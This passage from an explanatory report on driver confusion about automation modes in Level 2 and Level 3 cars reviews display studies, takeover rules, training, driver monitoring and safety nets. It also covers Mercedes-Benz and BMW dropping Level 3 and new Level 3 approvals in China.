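The answers would also provide estimates for the model in *A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, which assigns probabilities to what the driver believes in each mode. If drivers named Level 2 in 24 of 200 pauses during manual driving, the estimated probability of that error would be 12%. The researchers should count manual driving after Level 3 as a separate mode, because Ines was right about manual driving at 07:40 but wrong about it at 08:31:20, when the car had come from Level 3.

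A mediation model could then test whether the report works by changing felt duty. It consists of two equations:

- felt duty = *i* + *a* × report
- wrong answers about the mode = *j* + *c* × report + *b* × felt duty

"Report" is 1 for drivers who expect a report and 0 for the others, and *i* and *j* are constants. The product *ab* is the part of the effect that occurs through felt duty, and *c* is the rest. If expecting a report raised felt duty by 10 points, and each point was associated with 0.03 fewer wrong answers per session, the indirect effect would be 0.3 fewer wrong answers per session.

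That product is hard to interpret because the researchers would randomly assign the report but not the feeling of duty. People who trust the car a lot may feel less duty and also check the display less, which would make *b* look like an effect of duty when trust was behind both. Comparing drivers with and without the report avoids this problem but cannot by itself show that felt duty was the reason for any difference.

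The experiment would need about 200 people in each group, or 1,400 across all seven, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10% in the share of drivers who ever name the wrong mode. Counting every pause instead of classifying each driver once would probably reduce that number. The researchers could also begin with the four versions of the mixed car, which test most directly whether the feeling of duty or the belief about the mode comes first.

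## Ways to reduce the confusion, and makers' decisions on Level 3

Carmakers can try to reduce confusion before anyone knows whether it starts with drivers misunderstanding the mode or their own responsibility. They can change what the car displays, how it switches between modes, how drivers learn to use it and how it responds to drivers' mistakes. They can also offer fewer modes, as Mercedes-Benz and BMW did in 2026 by dropping Level 3, though neither gave confusion as the reason.

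### Displays that state the driver's duty

A car can display the driver's duty as well as the name of the mode. If it shows "Please supervise and correct" when Level 2 comes on, the driver does not have to work out her role from a green steering-wheel icon.

Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, tested this idea with 37 employees of BASt, the German federal road research institute. The employees watched short videos of dashboard displays for seven systems. Nineteen saw descriptive names such as "Automated Mode" and, for most systems, a reminder of the driver's role. The Level 3 reminder was "You may disengage, remain available for takeover". The other 18 saw names that resembled existing brand names, such as "Ultimate Pilot", and no reminders.

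| Question | Correct answers with descriptive names and reminders | Correct answers with brand-style names |
|---|---|---|
| What is your role? | 73% | 50% |
| Who performs the driving task? | 68% | 53% |
| How may you behave? | 68% | 51% |
| Which of six activities may you do? | 53% | 44% (not a significant difference) |

The descriptive display helped most with hands-free Level 2. Six of the 19 people who saw descriptive names could rank all the systems by level of automation, compared with none of the other 18.

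These scores partly measure whether people can read an instruction and repeat it, since more than half of the first group said they had relied on the reminders. That group still got more than a quarter of the questions about their role wrong. The names and the reminders changed together, so the study cannot show which helped. The brand-style names were also in English, a foreign language for the participants. Nobody drove, and everyone had a reason to look at the display, unlike a driver who has not noticed that the mode has changed.

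A larger online study also supports using plain words. In *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers' understanding*, Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) showed each of 1,080 people with experience of Level 2 one of 45 Level 2 displays. When the display included a hands-on-wheel icon and the words "Keep hands on steering wheel", 94.4% knew that they had to hold the wheel, compared with 87.8% with the icon alone and 82.5% with neither. Different drawings of the lane and the car ahead had no significant effect on whether people understood who was steering or controlling the speed. The instructions had already told everyone to keep their hands on the wheel, so the 82.5% figure probably overstates how many drivers would know this without a reminder.

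Displays were less helpful on the road in Gothenburg, where Kim and colleagues tested two. All three drivers who were unsure of the mode after a takeover request were using the same display. But 16 of the 19 attempts to switch on Level 3 when it was unavailable happened with the other display. The researchers did not attribute those attempts to the display, because both versions gave similar information and neither showed why Level 3 was unavailable. They suggest that a car should explain why a mode is unavailable or has switched off, especially when a driver repeats an error. A message such as "Level 2 off because you pressed the brake" would show the driver the rule she had missed.

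Kim and colleagues attribute the confusion after Level 3 to the design of the automation. A display can show that the car has switched to manual driving, but it cannot make the switch match what the driver expected. In their other analysis of the same drives, Novakazi and colleagues found errors with both displays and concluded that drivers' preconceptions were a major cause. Adding a sound may not be enough either, since some drivers in the study by Wilson and colleagues did not notice the automation switching off even though the car played a sound.

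#### Names for the person in the seat

BASt also proposes different names for the person's role. Shi's *User-Centered Communication of Automated Driving to Promote Road Safety* calls the person the "driver" in assisted mode (Levels 1 and 2), the "user" in automated mode (Level 3) and a "passenger" in autonomous mode (Levels 4 and 5). Shi argues that public information should concentrate on what to do in each role. Campaigns that stress how many people misuse a system can make misuse seem normal. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, and the German motoring club ADAC already use BASt's concept.

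Three roles are easier to remember than six levels, and they match what the person has to do. The words themselves are less convincing, because people also "use" Level 2, and German law still calls the person at Level 3 the driver. "Automated" and "autonomous" are also easy to mix up, which may be one reason Czupi and Shi's participants understood the Level 4 system fairly poorly even with the descriptive display.

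### A consistent rule for what follows Level 3

Kim and colleagues recommend that a car use the same logic for every mode change, regardless of which automation level was on or how the driver intervened. The driver could then learn a single rule, such as "When I take over, I do all the driving."

Ines's car already followed that rule after Level 3, but she did not know it. Consistency within one car helps only once the driver has learned how that car behaves. A rule shared by all manufacturers would help more, because what she learned in her own car would also apply in a hired one.

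Makers would still have to agree on whether the car switches to manual driving or returns to the previous mode when Level 3 ends. Most people in the 2024 survey expected manual driving, but returning to the previous mode makes a driver's wrong guess less dangerous. Switching to manual seems the better choice if the takeover request also includes what the driver must do next, for example "Steer and control your speed".

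A smaller change, adding a button so that on and off have one each, would remove state F from the worked example of Ines's car. In that state, she switches Level 2 on while trying to switch it off. With separate buttons, pressing "off" would do nothing, and she would be right to believe she was driving manually.

### Training

The Gothenburg drivers were unsure of the mode after their first takeover request but not after later ones, so a practice takeover before the first real trip might prevent much of this confusion. The dealer could arrange one in a simulator or, less realistically, in a parked car. Shi recommends teaching people to look around and understand the traffic before they switch the system off. Drivers who have learned this order may be less likely to grab the wheel as soon as they hear the tone.

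Explanations alone did not prevent misunderstandings in San Francisco or Gothenburg. If preconceptions are a large part of the problem, instructors should ask drivers what they expect the car to do and correct any mistakes, instead of listing the car's functions.

Drivers mostly learn to use automation by trial and error, according to research that Kim and colleagues cite. This works when the car makes the error obvious. Drivers who do not understand why something went wrong may keep making the same mistake, as some did with the brake and accelerator pedals in Gothenburg. Training does not reach people who borrow the car or buy it second-hand, and drivers who rarely use Level 3 gradually forget what they were taught.

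### Monitoring the driver

A driver-monitoring camera can catch some mode errors that a display cannot prevent, because it tracks where the driver is looking regardless of which mode she thinks is on. If she starts reading in Level 2 because she thinks Level 3 is on, the camera detects that she is looking away and the car sounds an alert.

At Level 3 the driver is allowed to read, so the camera must check only that she could respond. UN Regulation 157 requires the car to confirm that the driver is in her seat with her belt fastened, and to look for signs of availability such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. These checks provide a practical test of receptivity, which J3016 doesn't measure, though a driver absorbed in a film can still blink normally.

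In *Defining & Regulating Automated Driving*, a 2017 paper on British insurance research, Avery and Knight concluded that sensors that detect hands on the wheel are a relatively poor guide to alertness, and recommended monitoring the driver more directly. They also cite a Japanese experiment on drivers of highly automated cars who had nothing else to do, in which the most affected person showed signs of drowsiness after three minutes.

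Driver monitoring would not have detected Ines's mistake, because at 08:31:20 she was looking at the road with her hands on the wheel, as an attentive driver would. To detect it, the car would have had to sense that it was drifting and that nobody was correcting its path.

### Automatic stops and other safety nets

If nobody responds to a takeover request, the car can stop by itself. This would help the two Gothenburg drivers who moved their hands on the wheel and thought they had responded, but not someone who takes over and then misjudges the mode, because the car has already registered a response.

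Where the car stops matters as much as whether it stops. Avery and Knight warned that if a driver doesn't respond to a takeover request and the car stops in a lane of a fast road, it could cause a catastrophic crash. They wanted the system to pull over as far out of the traffic as possible. Many Level 3 systems work only in traffic jams, where the surrounding cars are slow, but these systems issue the request when the jam is ending. A car travelling at 60 km/h and braking at 4 metres per second squared takes about four seconds to stop. If the vehicles behind have sped up to 100 km/h by then, they approach the stopped car at 28 metres per second.

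Avery and Knight also recommended selling Level 2 and 3 features with what they called a safety net, meaning systems such as emergency braking and emergency lane keeping that work in any mode and act just before a crash. This is probably the best protection against Ines's error, because emergency lane keeping could have pushed her car back as it neared the marking, whatever she thought was on. In their model, these systems prevented about ten times as many crashes as Level 2 and Level 3 caused.

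That ratio depends on Avery and Knight's assumption that Level 3 drivers would not be allowed to do other things, and that few people would therefore buy such systems. They acknowledged that the number of new crashes would change substantially if regulators allowed drivers to do other things, which Germany did that same year.

### Failures without any warning

All these remedies work less well against silent failures, in which the system makes an error and issues no takeover request. Suppose Ines's car is in Level 3 and is about to hit a grey trailer across the lane because the system has classified it as open road. The display correctly shows that Level 3 is on and that she may look away, and she is not confused about the mode or her role.

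A display could instead show what the system has detected, so that a driver could spot what is missing. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this in a simulator with 48 drivers. They projected information onto the view ahead in one of three versions:

- coloured boxes around the objects the system had detected
- a green line along the path it planned to take
- both the boxes and the line

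A comparison group saw neither the boxes nor the green line. Each driver met six hazards that the system failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. When it failed, the pedestrian had no box, or the green line ran straight through the hazard.

Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 failures in the published totals (85%), with an average margin of about one second. None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. Drivers rated their awareness of the situation higher with the boxes, and those with higher ratings were more likely to take over. In the researchers' statistical model, all three displays helped indirectly by raising these ratings.

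Showing more information did not always help, since drivers who saw both the boxes and the line rated their awareness lower than those who saw only the boxes. The line mainly increased trust, by about 16 points on a scale where the average score was 46. It is doubtful that more trust helps drivers who have to notice when the system is wrong.

The indirect effect is weaker evidence than it looks because drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew the outcome. Someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may well remember having been alert, even if they weren't. Also, only 12 drivers used each display.

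The larger problem for Level 3 is that Wang and colleagues studied Level 2. Their drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and could supervise the system by comparing the boxes with what they saw through the windscreen. A Level 3 user reading e-mail will not notice a missing box, and if she had to check for one, she would lose the permission to stop supervising that defines Level 3.

The remedy therefore has to be in the car. A second kind of sensor can detect what the first has missed, so that the system brakes or requests a takeover. To use invented numbers, if cameras missed one obstacle in 10,000 and an independent laser scanner (lidar) missed one in 100, both would miss only one in a million. Real sensors are not fully independent, because fog or heavy spray can affect both. Lidar is also expensive, which became one of the arguments against selling Level 3 at all.

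### Removing modes

A maker could avoid confusion between automated modes by offering only one. If Ines's car had offered manual driving and Level 3 but no Level 2, it could not have returned to Level 2 after the jam. The experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues also supports offering a single automated mode. But Ines would have had to drive by hand on the open motorway, where many buyers most want help.

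Skipping Level 3 does not eliminate mode errors. In August 2026 the American football coach Kyle Shanahan described a crash in which he wrongly assumed that his Tesla's supervised driving system was on and bent down to pick up his phone. The car veered into oncoming traffic, and he suffered broken bones and a concussion. He had used the system for years, according to Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*. He had to watch the road whether or not the system was on, so he broke a rule as well as mistaking the mode.

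#### Two categories instead of six levels

Avery and Knight proposed simpler rules under which everything below Level 4 would count as "assisted driving", and the law would not relax the driver's duties. Driving would be "automated" only at Levels 4 and 5, where the person would be free to ignore the road. An automated car would have to cope with the failure of any single part and reach a safe place without human help.

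This gives drivers one rule, to keep watching, for every car that may need them. It would remove the change in the driver's duty between Level 2 and Level 3, and so remove the most dangerous kind of mode confusion. However, it would turn Level 3 into a very good Level 2 system. People supervise badly when a system rarely makes mistakes, and Avery and Knight's own paper reviews evidence of this. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act later put the legal boundary close to the line between Levels 2 and 3.

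#### Skipping Level 3

Several companies decided in the 2010s to avoid relying on a human backup. Google let employees try a motorway system on condition that they watched the road at all times. Cameras in the cars recorded some of them using their phones or napping, and the company chose to develop cars that needed no driver. Ford's head of product development, Raj Nair, said in 2017 that even trained engineers came to trust a test car so much that they felt no need to pay attention. Volvo planned to go directly to a system that would not depend on the driver in an emergency.

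Employees in Google's trial were told to supervise the system, as at Level 2, and the trial showed that people stop supervising. Although the trial is often used as an argument against Level 3, this finding is a reason to build systems that do not need supervision, including Level 3 systems. The argument does apply to Level 3 when someone who has lost track of the traffic must suddenly drive.

Skipping Level 3 proved difficult. Avery and Knight reported that Volvo aimed to offer Level 4 motorway driving by 2020 or 2021, and that Ford had a similar timetable for slow urban traffic. Neither company had sold such a car to private buyers by then. Waymo, the successor to Google's self-driving car project, did reach Level 4, but with robotaxis, whose passengers never have to take over.

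### The Level 3 cars that reached customers

Honda was the first maker to offer Level 3. In March 2021 it began leasing 100 Legend saloons in Japan with a traffic-jam feature that came on below about 30 km/h and worked up to about 50 km/h. Mercedes-Benz and BMW later offered Level 3 as an option on expensive cars.

| System | Market and launch | Top speed | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | Japan, 2021 | 50 km/h | Congested motorways |
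| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | Germany, 2022 | 95 km/h from late 2024 | Motorways |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | Nevada and California, late 2023 | 64 km/h (40 mph) | Certain motorways, daylight, good weather, clear markings |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Germany, March 2024 | 60 km/h | Motorways with separated carriageways, day or night |

BMW charged €6,000 for its Level 3 system in Germany. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* listed e-mail and streaming video among the activities allowed while the car drove. If the driver did not respond to a takeover request, the car would brake to a controlled stop.

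BMW also promoted itself as the first maker to offer both Level 3 and hands-free Level 2, and it later combined them in the 7 Series. The Level 2 system works at up to 130 km/h, so a driver leaving a traffic jam could switch from Level 3 to Level 2 and keep her hands in her lap, but she would now have to watch the road. In Level 2, a camera checks that she is paying attention.

#### Why Mercedes-Benz and BMW stopped

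Mercedes-Benz paused Drive Pilot in January 2026 and left it out of the revised S-Class. US customers had paid $2,500 a year for it, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. A spokesman said the system did not offer customers much benefit and that a better one would follow in two or three years.

In February it became public that BMW would drop Personal Pilot L3 from the revised 7 Series in April. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* reports the decision and points to expensive lidar sensors and a system that could not be used at normal motorway speeds. BMW itself cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. Its newer Level 2 package cost €1,450 in the iX3, less than a quarter of the price of Level 3.

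Neither company publicly blamed mode confusion, but a maker has little reason to publicize such a problem even if its customers were confused. The reasons they gave are still believable on their own, since few people will pay €6,000 for a system that lets them read e-mail only in traffic jams on certain roads.

Their replacements leave some of the confusion in place. Both companies now concentrate on advanced Level 2. BMW's version lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and Czupi and Shi's descriptive display made the most difference with that kind of system. Mercedes-Benz planned to offer its supervised door-to-door system to selected customers in California from December 2026, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. A car that handles city streets by itself but needs constant supervision may give drivers a stronger impression that they are off duty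 than a traffic-jam feature did.

### New approvals and plans

In December 2025, by contrast, China's industry ministry conditionally approved two Level 3 models, one from Changan for traffic jams at up to 50 km/h and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand for up to 80 km/h. The Arcfox cars drive on set routes, including the motorway to Beijing's Daxing airport. A second round was under way in October 2026, according to an official's conference remarks reported in TMTPost's *工信部装备工业一司郭守刚：L3级自动驾驶产品第二批准入试点工作正在进行* (2026).

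Other makers in China are still testing. According to Lambert's *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (2026), Volkswagen received a permit in October to test on public roads in Hefei and wants its technology ready in 2027, but it cannot sell Level 3 cars under that permit. In December BYD announced a permit for tests at up to 120 km/h. One of its executives had said in October that sales could begin in 2028, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026).

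The higher speed makes Level 3 more useful but also makes a takeover harder. In ten seconds, a car covers 167 metres at 60 km/h and 333 metres at 120 km/h.

China's compulsory safety standard for 2027 also covers communication between car and driver and the information that makers give users, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). Regulators could use it to require common mode names or a common rule for takeovers. Such rules could matter soon, because 70.5% of new passenger cars in China had Level 2 by July 2026, and most buyers of a Level 3 car there will probably have habits from driving Level 2 cars.

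General Motors plans to introduce eyes-off driving in the United States on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ. Petrol SUVs and pickups will follow, but the company has not said when (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). The market analyst Sam Abuelsamid says that a group of companies is aiming for 2028, and he expects customers to pay more readily for these systems because they can use the time for something else (St. John and Householder, 2026, *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'*). It is unclear where GM will be able to offer its system, since makers have to seek approval state by state.

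GM has tested hundreds of volunteers in a simulator, some of them while they played the mobile game Candy Crush. Its researchers measure how many seconds a driver needs to take full control. They also want drivers not to take over when the car is handling the situation. This aim is unusual and welcome, because an unnecessary takeover can be as dangerous as a late one.

GM's choice of name is less promising. St. John and Householder describe the new system as the next generation of Super Cruise, the name of GM's Level 2 system since 2017. If GM keeps the name, Super Cruise could allow drivers to look away from the road in some Cadillacs but not in others.

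### What such small fleets can reveal about crashes

By 16 October 2026, the Arcfox fleet had driven just over 150,000 kilometres, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). This is far too little to show how safe Level 3 is. Suppose ordinary drivers on similar roads have one injury crash every 10 million kilometres, a rough figure for European motorways. A fleet ten times as dangerous would still have an 86% chance of covering 150,000 kilometres without an injury crash. The fleet would have to drive about 30 million kilometres without an injury crash, 200 times the distance so far, to show with 95% confidence that it was no more dangerous than ordinary drivers.

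Crashes caused by mode confusion would be even harder to find. If Ines had hit another car at 08:31:22, Level 3 would have been off for 16 seconds, and a simple count of crashes by active mode would have listed hers as manual driving. Investigators would also need to look at crashes in the first minute or so after a takeover.

Takeovers are much more common than crashes, so even a small fleet could provide useful evidence about mode errors. If the Arcfox cars handed back control once every 10 kilometres, they would already have produced about 15,000 takeovers. Their records could show how often drivers then let the car drift or pressed the wrong button. But these drivers repeat the same routes and may learn where to expect takeovers. Private owners on unfamiliar roads would probably make more mistakes.
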